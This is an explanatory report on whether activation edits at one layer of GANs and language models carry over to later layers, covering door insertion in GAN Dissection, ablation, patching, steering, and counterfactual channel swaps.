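# Whether edits to one layer of a generative model carry over to later layers, and what this means for explaining the model

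## What it means for an edit to one layer to carry over

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces images, sound or text. It runs an input through a long series of layers. For an image generator, the input is usually a latent code (a list of random numbers), and for a language model it is the text so far. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic. The numbers a layer computes on one run are its activations.

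People usually control a generative model from outside, through its latent code or prompt. They can also stop at one layer, change a few activations, and run the remaining layers on the result. Such an edit can add a door to a generated church or make a chatbot's answers cheerful, but it may also have no effect or an unintended one. The outcome depends on the layers after the edited one, and an edit "carries over" to the extent that its intended effect persists through them.

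### A generator as a sequence of layers

In the simplest design, each layer takes only the output of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs the picture. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) writes this as yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), where Gᵢ is layer i and yᵢ is its output. The paper studies generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing against a second network that sorts real pictures from generated ones.

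A generative model can be split at any layer into h, the layers up to the split, and f, the layers after it. The latent code z becomes activations r = h(z), and these become the image x = f(r) = f(h(z)). *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses this notation to show that r must already contain the information about every object visible in the image, since f computes the image from r alone. The open question is how r represents that information.

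In an image generator, r is typically a stack of grids of numbers, called channels or units. The layer that Bau and colleagues edited most has 512 channels. Some channels correspond to one kind of object, such as trees, with high numbers where the picture will have that object and low numbers elsewhere. An edit replaces r with some altered r′ and computes f(r′). The layers inside h have already run, so the edit doesn't change them.

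Most language models use a different design, the transformer, in which layers add to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the arithmetic, which in this report's notation is rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ. Here r is the residual stream, aᵢ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and mᵢ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. The rᵢ on the right-hand side is a skip connection, which carries numbers past a layer unchanged.

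*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there through the last layer by default, unless a later layer subtracts it. The paper also reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do subtract, by reading part of the stream and writing back its negative. In a plain chain, a layer's contribution doesn't carry over by default, because every layer computes its whole output anew.

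### Kinds of edit, and how long they last

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled because there is nothing special about an activation of zero. Insertion instead adds a feature by setting chosen channels to a value typical of that feature. To insert doors, Bau and colleagues used the channels' mean activation at places where the image contains a door.

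Patching replaces activations with ones saved from another run. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one layer's activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", substitutes the saved activations at that layer, and checks the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch preserves the language and the type of question, while a blunt ablation would disrupt them.

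A fourth method, steering, adds a vector v to the stream with strength α, so that r becomes r + αv. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) obtain v by averaging a layer's activations over texts that express a concept such as joy and subtracting the average over texts that don't.

All of these edits are temporary. Activations exist for one run, and a language model makes a new run for every word or word-piece it writes, so making a whole paragraph cheerful requires repeating the edit each time. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a hook, a small piece of code attached to a layer's output, adds the vector again at every step. Removing the hook restores the original model. A weight edit, by contrast, changes the model itself. It applies to every input, including those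 the editor never tried, and lasts until someone restores the old values.

Normally a changed activation goes to every later component that takes it as input. Path patching delivers the change to only one of them, while the rest get the original value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states that editing a component is equivalent to editing all its outgoing connections at once. Rewording the prompt is not an edit in this sense. It can reveal that the model is sensitive to a word, but, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes, it does not identify where or how the model uses that word.

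### What can happen after the edit

A feed-forward network computes in one direction, from input to output, so after an edit it computes all later layers from the edited values. In this mechanical sense, an edit always carries over, and asking whether it did is uninformative.

An edit to one layer may carry over in three senses. It may change later activations by an amount that matters, it may change them in the way they would have changed if the model had produced the feature itself, and it may affect the output. According to *Neural FOXP2* (2026), later layers can amplify, rotate or attenuate an injected change. A change can also disappear even if no later layer counteracts it. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a vector v to the original activation r has no effect when Wv = 0, because W(r + v) = Wr. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations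 from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider such cases harmless for most purposes.

A toy calculation shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes max(0, d − 2s), where d and s are the activations of a "door" channel and a "sky" channel at the same spot in the image. A door appears there if the result is above zero.

| Spot and edit | d | s | d − 2s | Output |
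| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, no edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building, raise d to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sky, no edit | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Sky, raise d to 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sky, raise d to 1 and set s to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sky, raise d to 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising d to 1 produces a door on the building but not in the sky. The change reaches the unit in the sky and raises its sum from −2 to −1, but the cut-off at zero then removes its effect, which is an example of suppression. The formula is invented, but Bau and colleagues found the same outcome in a real model, where the insertion that put doors on church walls put none in the sky.

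We can attribute the missing door to the edit as easily as to the later unit. When the model draws a door without an edit, there is a building and no sky, so d = 1 and s = 0. Raising d alone reproduces only half of that state, and the door comes back when we also set s to 0.

Raising d to 3 also brings it back. The unit gives 1, as it does on a building, so its output is the same for both successful sky edits. But any other later unit that takes d as input now gets 3, a value that no ordinary door produces in this toy, and any unit that takes s still gets "sky". The edit survives and appears in the output, but the layers in between are in a state that the model might never reach without an edit.

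Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, call an edit faithful if the unedited model could also have produced the resulting images. This criterion is a useful check against garbage, but an edit can meet it without carrying over to later layers. The failed attempt to add a door to the sky meets it, since the output is just the original image.

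### Suppression, backups and brute strength in real models

The toy unit needs two conditions, a door signal and no sky. Heimersheim and Nanda generalise this with logic gates. If a component C needs both A and B, switching on A alone does nothing, but removing A from a working circuit breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, switching on A alone is enough, and removing A does nothing because B still suffices. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model, showing that when several components can each tip a result, patching any one of them flips it, while ablating any one may leave it unchanged. So when a single edit has no visible effect, the model could be wired in quite different ways.

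Later layers sometimes compensate for an edit, but a weak effect alone does not show that they did. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports weight edits to nine neighbouring layers of a Llama model. Individually, the edits lowered the test score by between 4.9 and 21.2 points, and these losses add up to 99.5. Editing all nine layers together lowered the score by 34.3 points. If later layers had been repairing much of each single edit, one would expect the joint loss to exceed the sum of the single losses, but it was only about a third of that sum. The paper lists redundancy, a shared bottleneck later in the model and the limited range of the score as possible reasons, and does not decide between them.

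How far an edit spreads also depends on which layer is edited. Csordás and colleagues ran the language model Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems with and without one layer, and measured how much each later layer's contribution aᵢ + mᵢ changed relative to its original size. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though the late layers mattered about as much for the model's predictions. So an edit can change the output while hardly changing what later layers contribute. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar decline with depth in protein models, although several of them also had a stretch of early layers with little influence.

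Weight edits give some support to the idea that changing earlier layers works better. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) restricted one such edit to part of the network. In three of its models, which have 28 to 32 layers, editing the first 13 to 16 layers gave 95% of the full benefit, whereas an edit that started from the last layer and worked backwards needed 19 to 31 layers to do the same. In the model Phi, editing only the first 26 layers gave 123% of the full edit's gain on one benchmark, so also editing the last few layers reduced the gain. The paper suggests that a late edit has to undo a decision already made. It also cites a study of creativity in which the later layers produced the effect, so the advantage of early edits probably applies to particular behaviours rather than being a general rule about depth.

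Brute strength has a precise counterpart in transformers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the scores for the next word, after one adds αv to the stream, as

N(r + αv + R(α)) · Wᵀ

where N rescales its input to a standard size, Wᵀ turns the result into one score per word, and R(α) stands for everything the later layers contribute. The added αv rides the skip connections to the end and grows without limit as α grows. R(α) does not, because each layer rescales its input before computing anything. For a large enough α the sum is practically all αv, and the prompt drops out of the answer. This is the toy's d = 3 taken to the extreme: no later layer can hold the edit back, and there is nothing left for it to be an edit of.

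Moderate strengths work better. Across eleven language models, the probability of most words related to the concept rose with α, peaked, and then fell. But the models got worse at predicting ordinary text as soon as α moved away from zero, at first roughly in proportion to α².

### Inputs that go around the edited layer

The formula x = f(r) holds only if everything the later layers use passes through r. Many generators don't meet this condition. In BigGAN, one of the image models that Härkönen and colleagues study, every layer also receives the latent code z, so yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁, z). In StyleGAN, the first layer starts from a constant, and everything specific to the image enters at successive layers through a vector w computed from z. The formula for such models is therefore x = f(r, z), and an edit to r alone leaves the later layers combining the edited r with information from the original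 z.

In the toy example, suppose the code supplies another number c, which is 1 when the code calls for sky at that spot, and the later unit computes max(0, d − 2s − 2c). Raising d to 1 and setting s to 0 worked before, but now gives 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, so the output is 0 again. Raising d to 3 while leaving s at 1 also fails, since 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. One can raise d to 5, with all the side effects that brings, or change c as well. The edit fails even though nothing has gone wrong in the edited layer, because c is not in that layer.

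Transformers also have routes around an edit. If one ablates a single attention head, the skip connection still carries the rest of the residual stream forward, and later layers can often work from that. Replacing the whole stream at one position in the text closes this route, but attention in later layers also draws on other positions, which still hold information from the original prompt. For example, if one replaces the state at the last word of a "Colosseum" prompt with the state from a "Louvre" prompt, a later attention head can still retrieve "Colosseum" from a few positions back. Some experiments, such as those in *Copying Before Suppression*, replace the state at one position across a band of layers, which at least overwrites anything that layers inside the band bring back.

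### Why explanations depend on carry-over

People edit models to get better pictures, but edits are also the main evidence for claims about how a model works. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that saying an attention head mediates a behaviour, or a feature controls it, is a causal claim and needs causal evidence. In the standard test, researchers fix some activations at a new value, leave the rest of the computation intact and compare the outputs. If the model then refuses requests more often, this shows, according to Joshi and colleagues, that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

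The gap between those conclusions depends largely on what later layers do. The experimenter observes f(r′), the result after the later layers f have processed the edited representation r′, and f may be most of the network. If the output doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or later layers may have suppressed the change, replaced the missing part, or outweighed it through a path that bypasses the component. If the output does change, the effect may have come by a route the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a worked example of this. The result also depends on the replacement value and the measure of success, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave both unstated.

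Getting a model to produce a specific new answer is better evidence about the edited features than getting it to drop its old one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tried to switch a language model from one answer to another by turning down the internal features tied to the old answer and turning up those tied to the new one. On its questions about the USA, the old answer disappeared in 92.8% of cases and the new one appeared in 31.4%. With randomly chosen features of matched size, the old answer still disappeared in 83.4% of cases, but the new one appeared in only 4.6%. The loss of the old answer is weak evidence because almost any sufficiently large disturbance will cause it, whereas a specific new answer is much less likely to appear by accident.

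## Placing doors in generated church images

The example of the door that did not appear in the sky comes from a larger study, in which Bau and colleagues edited one layer of an image generator to add chosen objects to pictures or remove them.

The generators are Progressive GANs, a design from 2018, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the first study, gives the dimensions. Fifteen convolutional layers turn a latent code of 512 numbers into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. In layer 4, where most of the edits take place, each of the 512 channels is a grid of 8 by 8 activations, so one grid position corresponds roughly to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The layers run in sequence, so no input bypasses the edited layer.

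### Matching channels to objects

To find out which channels go with which objects, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, a separate model that labels every pixel of a picture with the object it belongs to. Write s_c(x) for its map of object c in picture x, with 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. They enlarged a channel's grid to the size of the picture, marked every pixel where the channel exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked region with the object's region. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

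IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

with both counts taken over a large sample of images. Two regions of equal size that share half their area score 1/3. One channel in the dining-room model scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Each pairing of channel and object gets its own threshold, namely the one that makes the marked region most informative about where the object is (formally, the highest ratio of mutual information to joint entropy).

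Channels that match objects are concentrated in the middle of the network. In the living-room model, the first layer has almost none, layers 4 to 7 have many, and from layer 10 on the channels mostly match edges, colours and materials. About ten layers can therefore still act on an edit made at layer 4.

The labels agree fairly well with human judgement. For 201 of the 512 channels in one layer of the living-room model, at least half of the human annotators chose the same word. The segmentation method gave 154 of those channels a confident label, and most raters accepted 149 of these labels. The method can't label things it has no word for, so one channel that reliably marked the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some images got no label.

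### Finding the channels that cause an object

A channel can be active wherever the picture will have a tree and still play no part in drawing the tree. To test for a causal role, Bau and colleagues split the layer's activations r into those they force, which belong to a set of channels U at a set of positions P, and the rest. Ablation then gives the picture x_a = f(0, rest), and insertion gives x_i = f(k, rest), where k holds the channels' mean values for the object. The average causal effect (ACE) of U on object c compares the two pictures:

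ACE = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here E is an average over latent codes and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the segmentation scores by the object's usual frequency so that rare and common objects are comparable. For example, if doors normally cover 1% of the relevant pixels, 3% after insertion and 0.2% after ablation, the ACE is (3 − 0.2)/1 = 2.8. A set of channels can therefore have a high ACE by creating the object, by being necessary for it, or by a combination of the two.

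There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels out of 512, so trying every set is impossible. Bau and colleagues instead gave each channel a dial α between 0 and 1. At a forced position, partial ablation turns r into (1 − α)r, and partial insertion turns it into αk + (1 − α)r. They then adjusted all 512 dials by gradient descent to minimise

−ACE + λ‖α‖

where the second term penalises large dial settings and so favours a small set of channels. The dials start in proportion to each channel's IoU with the object. At the end, the 20 channels with the highest dials are kept and the others go back to zero.

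The optimiser searched for a small set of channels that could have the same effect as all 512. Most positions in a church picture are sky, grass or trees, and training on them would have provided little information about doors. So half of each training batch came from positions that already had a door, and the other half from positions that had none but would get one if all 512 channels took their door values. The search therefore used only positions where setting all 512 channels would result in a door.

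### Removing objects and artifacts

In the conference-room model, ablating 20 channels per object removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms, and in some scenes the model replaced the window with a similar object, such as a painting. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove from rooms that need them. Conference rooms have chairs more or less by definition, and building codes require windows in bedrooms.

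Redundancy could explain the same results. The living-room model has 65 channels in layer 4 that match sofas, so ablating 20 would leave most of them active. In a kitchen model that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, windows often appeared while the channel that best matched parts of windows was inactive. If chairs have more channels than curtains do, ablating 20 channels for each will shrink the chairs and erase the curtains, regardless of what the model has learned about conference rooms. Ablating larger sets of chair channels would help distinguish the explanations.

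Trees in the church model fall between these cases. In the 2020 study, ablating the 20 channels with the highest IoU for trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images and left the buildings intact. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had stood. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model computes parts of the building that are hidden behind trees in the finished picture. But later layers could instead be filling the gap based on the wall on either side, and the pictures alone don't rule that out.

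Some channels are linked to defects instead of objects. A person looked at the ten images that most activated each channel in layer 4 and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 channels associated with visible artifacts. Bau and colleagues ablated these 20 and measured the change with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of an image classifier's activations on real and generated images. A lower FID means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random channels left it at 43.17. Human judges found the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time.

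The test used 10,000 images that strongly activated the artifact channels, so an average image would improve less. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, reports a different pair of figures, 52.87 and 32.11. That is a drop of 39%, close to the 37% drop in the first pair.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), Tousi, Jeong and colleagues later found limits to this repair when they ablated artifact channels in layer 6 of Progressive GANs. Some defects remained, including a hole in a church wall, because several channels shared the same defect and the top 20 did not include them all. Ablating more channels shrank a stain in the sky but also made the trees and the church worse.

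Turning suspect channels down without zeroing them, one layer at a time through the first six layers, gave better results. The table gives FID for images that people had marked as defective. The automatic method from *GAN Dissection* ranks channels by the FID of the images that activate them most.

| Treatment | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
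| 20 random channels | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Automatic method from *GAN Dissection* | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Channels chosen with a trained classifier, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Channels turned down in six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |

On faces, the *GAN Dissection* method made the pictures worse than no treatment. The six-layer method did better, but spreading the edit over several layers may not be the whole reason, because the method also changes a fifth of the channels in each layer and scales them down gently. It sometimes removed a person's glasses while repairing the background.

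### Doors on walls and none in the sky

To insert a door, Bau and colleagues set the 20 door channels of layer 4 to their mean door values at a single chosen grid position. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building. The forced values were the same every time, but each door's size, angle, colour and material suited its building, so the later layers determined those details. Where the building already had a door, the edit could make it larger.

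Edits at most positions produced no door. They worked well on brick walls and especially well on existing windows, but produced nothing in trees or sky. An average over positions would hide these differences, so Bau and colleagues also reported the causal effect separately for each type of object at the edited position.

The pattern doesn't depend on how Bau and colleagues chose the channels. In their 2020 study, they skipped the optimisation and took the 20 channels with the highest IoU for doors. They set each to a level it exceeds only 1% of the time and repeated the edit at every grid position in 10,000 images, for a total of 640,000 insertions. A segmentation network counted the new door pixels. Doors were again easy to add to buildings and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

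A generative network needs computation to fit an inserted feature to its surroundings, and an edit near the output leaves few layers to do this. In *Spatially Controllable Image Synthesis with Internal Representation Collaging*, Suzuki, Koyama and colleagues (2018) blended a region of one image's activations into another's at different layers. When the two images had very different layouts, edits confined to the layers nearest the output tended to produce artifacts, with the pasted feature appearing in the image but not fitting its surroundings.

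### Following the edit through the later layers

In a supplement, Bau and colleagues traced what happens between layer 4 and the picture. They inserted the 20 door channels at a sample of single positions, ran the model with and without the edit, and compared the activations at every later layer. Some channels normally carry much larger numbers than others, so they divided each channel's change by that channel's usual size. For a layer with channels u, the measure is

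change = average over u of ( |r′_u − r_u| / usual size of |r_u| )

where r_u is the unedited activation and r′_u the edited one. A value of 0.1 would mean that activations moved by a tenth of their usual size.

The change starts small and grows to a peak at layer 12. At layer 14, the last layer before the picture's colours, the change is larger for insertions on or near a building than for those near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues also plotted separate curves for insertions that did and did not produce a visible change, but they gave no numbers for the gap.

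If the average covers the whole grid, as the description suggests, some of the growth up to layer 12 comes from the edit's effect spreading to more activations. The edit forces 20 of 512 channels at 1 of 64 positions, or about one activation in 1,600. The next convolution mixes all the channels and reaches into neighbouring positions, so many more activations change, even if none changes much. The measure can't separate this spread from a signal getting stronger.

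Bau and colleagues sorted the insertions by whether the picture changed, so a gap between the two groups' curves had to appear by the end. The layer where the curves separate would be more informative. If they separate at layer 5, the door signal fails almost at once, but if they stay together until layer 10, several layers process something like a door before it disappears.

The measure also gives only the size of a change, not its direction. A change of a given size might match the one an ordinary door makes at that layer, or it might be diffuse and incoherent. Testing for coherence would require comparing the edited activations at each layer with those at places where the model draws a door without an edit, and the trace doesn't include that comparison.

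### Two explanations for the missing door

In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau and colleagues write that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't suit its context. The 2020 study says the model has a learned structure that "prevents it from rendering nonsensical output". *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) repeats this view and treats the failure to add a door as a sign that the generator learned rules from its data. On this account, the later layers contain something like the knowledge that doors belong on walls.

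The other explanation is that the edit itself was contradictory, as in the toy door-and-sky calculation. It changed only 20 channels, and the other 492 at the same position kept the values of a patch of sky.

Both accounts agree that the later layers turn this mixture into sky. They differ over what blocks the door, and one can test that by changing either the rest of the position or its surroundings. In the simplest case, where only one of the two does the blocking, the results would be:

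| Edit at a sky position | If the other channels there block the door | If the surrounding positions block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force the 20 door channels | No door | No door |
| Replace all 512 channels with those of a door | Door | No door |
| Force the 20 door channels and turn the surroundings into wall | No door | Door |

### Replacing every channel at a position

Herdt and Maass (2024), in *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, made the edit in the middle row, but on other models. They copied all the activations at one grid position of a generated image, which they call an activation vector, and pasted them over other positions. They report that this lets them paint structures into any context, and contrast it with the failure to put a door in the sky.

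Their main painting example uses a generator of microscope images of stained tissue. They assigned an activation vector to each colour in a rough mask, shrank the mask to the 6 by 6 grid of a hidden layer, and replaced the activations in each cell with the vector for its colour. The chosen tissue, including a rare skin cancer, appeared where the mask placed it and stayed there when they varied the random input. However, a patch of tumour among other tissue is much less odd than a door in the sky. They also give no success rate.

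Herdt and Maass's tests on StyleGAN2, a later image generator, offer a closer parallel. Using models that generate wild animals, churches and tissue, they took vectors from a layer with a 16 by 16 grid and pasted each one in two ways, over the whole layer and in small, regularly spaced blocks with other activations in between. They call a feature tileable if both versions show the same structure. Fur is tileable, since a layer full of fur vectors gives a picture full of fur. Eyes are not tileable, because an eye vector pasted in blocks produced a regular grid of eyes, in places where no animal has them, while the same vector pasted over the whole layer produced one long stretched eye at the top and fur everywhere else.

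To sort features automatically, they picked a random position in each of 2,048 images, made both versions, and compared the pasted areas using the activations of an image classifier. They counted a feature as tileable if the pasted areas were highly similar.

The later layers rendered the grid of eyes despite its absurd arrangement, which is evidence that they do not suppress implausible edits in general. The stretched eye shows that surroundings still matter. The same vector produced an eye when placed among other activations but mostly fur when surrounded by copies of itself, which suggests that an eye depends on contrast with its surroundings. Very small blocks sometimes failed to appear, and blocks two or three positions wide worked best. A block two positions wide on a 16 by 16 grid covers the same share of the picture as one position on the 8 by 8 grid where Bau and colleagues inserted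 their doors, so the doors were probably not too small to appear.

When all the channels are replaced, every pasted number comes from an ordinary run of the model, and the numbers are consistent with one another. This makes the edit different in kind from turning one channel up until it overwhelms the rest. It is also a reply to one possible objection, that replacing all the channels succeeds only because it changes far more numbers than an edit to 20 of them.

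Herdt and Maass list three limits. In StyleGAN2, what a vector produces also depends on the inputs that enter after the painted layer. Non-tileable features stretch when they fill a large area, so they are hard to use in automatic painting. The vectors in the tissue model also carry the colour of the stain, so painting can put two stains into one image, which the fully trained model never does by itself. The later layers did not make the colours match, so they don't enforce every regularity of the training images.

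### What other evidence adds

Bau and colleagues remark in *GAN Dissection* that setting all the channels at a position to their mean values for an object tends to produce that object strongly. This hints that the explanation by contradictory channels holds for the original models, since the remark concerns the same kind of generator. But they also had to select positions where replacing all the channels would produce a door, so the replacement presumably fails in some places, and they don't say whether the sky is one of them.

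*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) reports a related test. It cut small patches out of a layer's activations, ran the later layers on each patch alone, and compared the results with same-sized crops from complete images. From layer 4 of a Progressive GAN onwards, a patch usually produced the same object with or without its neighbours. Most of what determines the object therefore lies within the patch, which again suggests that the channels at the edited position matter most. However, the test removed the neighbours without replacing them with contradictory ones, so a patch that produces a door on its own might not produce one when surrounded by sky.

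Later layers can use context to fill in details that an edit leaves open. *PandA* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2022) decomposes the activations of five generators, including a Progressive GAN, into parts (where something is) and appearances (what it looks like). An appearance is a direction across all the channels at a position. Moving the activations at a foreground object's positions towards the "background" appearance removed the object in all five generators and replaced it with a background that suited each picture. As with the doors that matched their buildings, the edit determines what kind of thing goes there, and the later layers determine the details from the rest of the activations. However, since a background fits almost anywhere, the experiment does not show what happens to an object that clashes with its surroundings.

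Together these results make the leftover sky channels the likelier obstacle, with the neighbouring positions playing a smaller part. Learned rules could still be involved. The later weights let sky channels outweigh door channels, and whether this is a learned rule depends on whether layer 4 ever produces both signals in the same place without an edit. If it never does, training didn't shape a response to the mixture, and the missing door is only what the weights happen to compute from an unfamiliar input. If it does, cancelling the weaker signal is part of the model's normal processing. The walls that appeared after the tree ablation would be an example of such cancelling, provided that layer 4 had already computed them behind the trees. A search of ordinary runs for sky positions with active door channels could show which explanation is right for doors.

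Bau and colleagues ended their paper by asking why a door can't go in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal. The 2020 study ran a much larger door test but didn't trace the signal any further, and Herdt and Maass got around the suppression without explaining it. No published experiment appears to have identified the channels or weights that suppress the door. One could look for them by forcing the 20 door channels at a sky position, setting the other 492 to their door values a few at a time, and noting which ones bring the door back and at which layer.

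## Swapping groups of channels between two generated images

When Bau and colleagues inserted doors, they forced the same values into every picture, and these values often didn't fit the other channels at that position. Besserve and colleagues instead take the new values from a second generated image. They copy a group of channels from the model's run for the second image into its run for the first, and the remaining layers then produce a hybrid of the two images. If the group contains everything the layer encodes about hair, the hybrid should show the first person with the second person's hair.

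The method needs no labels, so it works without a segmentation network or a list of objects. It also comes with a theory of when such a swap should succeed, based on treating the trained generator as a causal model.

### The generator as a causal model

A structural causal model is a list of assignments, each of which computes one variable from others. An intervention replaces one assignment and leaves the rest unchanged. A trained generator has this form, because each layer computes its activations from earlier ones. Researchers know every assignment in a generator and can replace any of them, whereas those who study an economy or a disease have to guess at the assignments. They can also ask the counterfactual question of what a particular picture would have looked like if some channels had taken other values.

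Split a layer's activations into u, the values of a chosen group of channels U, and v, the values of all the others. The latent code z determines both, and the later layers compute the picture x = f(u, v). Forcing the group to a fixed value k gives f(k, v). The counterfactual mapping applies this edit to a picture:

C(x) = f(k, v(z)), where z is the code that produces x

This requires that no two codes produce the same picture, which Besserve and colleagues assume. Let X be the set of all pictures that the unedited model can produce. The mapping is faithful if C(x) is in X whenever x is. An unfaithful edit may produce garbage, for instance because a very large forced value saturates later units. It may also produce a sensible picture of something new, such as an elephant in a china shop. Besserve and colleagues want sensible new pictures too, although their definition classes the edits that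 produce them as unfaithful.

A transformation T that turns pictures in X into pictures in X is intrinsically disentangled with respect to U if one can carry it out by changing the group alone. That is, for every state (u, v) that the layer reaches, there is some u′ with

T(f(u, v)) = f(u′, v)

Disentanglement methods more commonly look for one number in the latent code per property. Models usually draw these numbers independently, so properties tied to different numbers must also be independent. But some properties, such as skin colour and hair colour, are correlated in photographs of people. Channels inside the network can depend on the same latent numbers, so they can be correlated and still be changed separately.

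Proposition 1 states that a counterfactual mapping is faithful exactly when it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to U. The edit changes only u by construction, so disentanglement requires only that the results stay in X, which is the definition of faithful. This half of the proposition therefore nearly restates the definitions.

The other half gives a sufficient condition. The edit is faithful if the group takes the value k on some ordinary run and no latent number feeds both U and the other channels. One part of the code then determines u, and a separate part determines v. Combining the first part from a run where u = k with the second part from z gives a complete code that generates exactly the edited picture without any edit.

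Real generators usually don't satisfy this condition, because their first layer mixes every latent number into every channel. Any separation between groups has to come from the learned weights, and experiments are needed to show whether it exists.

### Modules as factors of a product

A module is a group that can vary independently of the rest of its layer. Let R be the set of all states (u, v) that the layer reaches on ordinary runs, R_U the set of values the group reaches, and R_V the set of values the other channels reach. U is a module if

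R = R_U × R_V

The right-hand side is a Cartesian product, the set of all pairs with one member from each set. Suppose a group has two states, dark hair and blond hair, and the other channels also have two, indoors and outdoors. The group is a module if and only if the model can reach all four combinations. How often it reaches each one doesn't matter, so blond hair indoors could be a hundred times rarer than the others.

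According to Proposition 2, any change to a module that keeps its value within R_U is intrinsically disentangled, because the new pair is also in R. This is the best case for carry-over, since some ordinary run of the model reaches the same state, and the later layers turn it into a picture in X. The door channels would fail this test if layer 4 never combines door values with the sky values around them.

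### Making hybrids and finding the groups

To make a hybrid, Besserve and colleagues draw two latent codes, z₁ and z₂, and generate an image from each. They then run the later layers on the group's values from the second image and everything else from the first:

hybrid = f(u(z₂), v(z₁))

The swap replaces the group's channels at every position, whereas the door edit changed only one. Both parts of the hybrid state come from ordinary runs, but unless U is a module, the model may never produce that combination by itself.

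Repeating the swap for many pairs of codes shows which parts of the picture the group affects. The influence map of U is the average absolute change at each pixel:

IM(U) = E |f(u(z₂), v(z₁)) − f(u(z₁), v(z₁))|

Without the absolute value, changes in opposite directions would cancel out. If one swap brightens a pixel by 0.3 and another darkens it by 0.3, the plain average is 0 but the average absolute change is 0.3.

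To find the groups, Besserve and colleagues make an influence map for every channel. They smooth each map, mark the quarter of the pixels with the most influence, and stack the results into a matrix S with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates S as a product WH of two matrices without negative entries. Each row of H is a template map, such as one that covers the edges of the picture. Each row of W gives the amount of each template in one channel's map, and the channel joins the group whose template has the largest weight. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

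Besserve and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct groups in a toy model. In this model, each group has its own latent number and affects some part of the picture that no other group affects. For example, the background might be the only group that affects the edges. The picture is the sum of the groups' contributions, so no later layer can suppress or reshape them. The proof therefore doesn't address the problem with the door edit.

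An influence map also shows only where in the image a channel matters, so a channel for hair colour and one for hair length would have similar maps and end up in the same group. The method suits CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because its faces are aligned and hair appears in roughly the same place in each one.

### Hybrid faces

The first model is a β-VAE. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into latent codes and reconstruct them, and the β version's training also encourages the numbers in each code to be independent of one another. Clustering the model's channels into three groups produced one each for background, face and hair. Swapping the face group put the second person's facial features on the first person's head without changing the hair or leaving visible seams.

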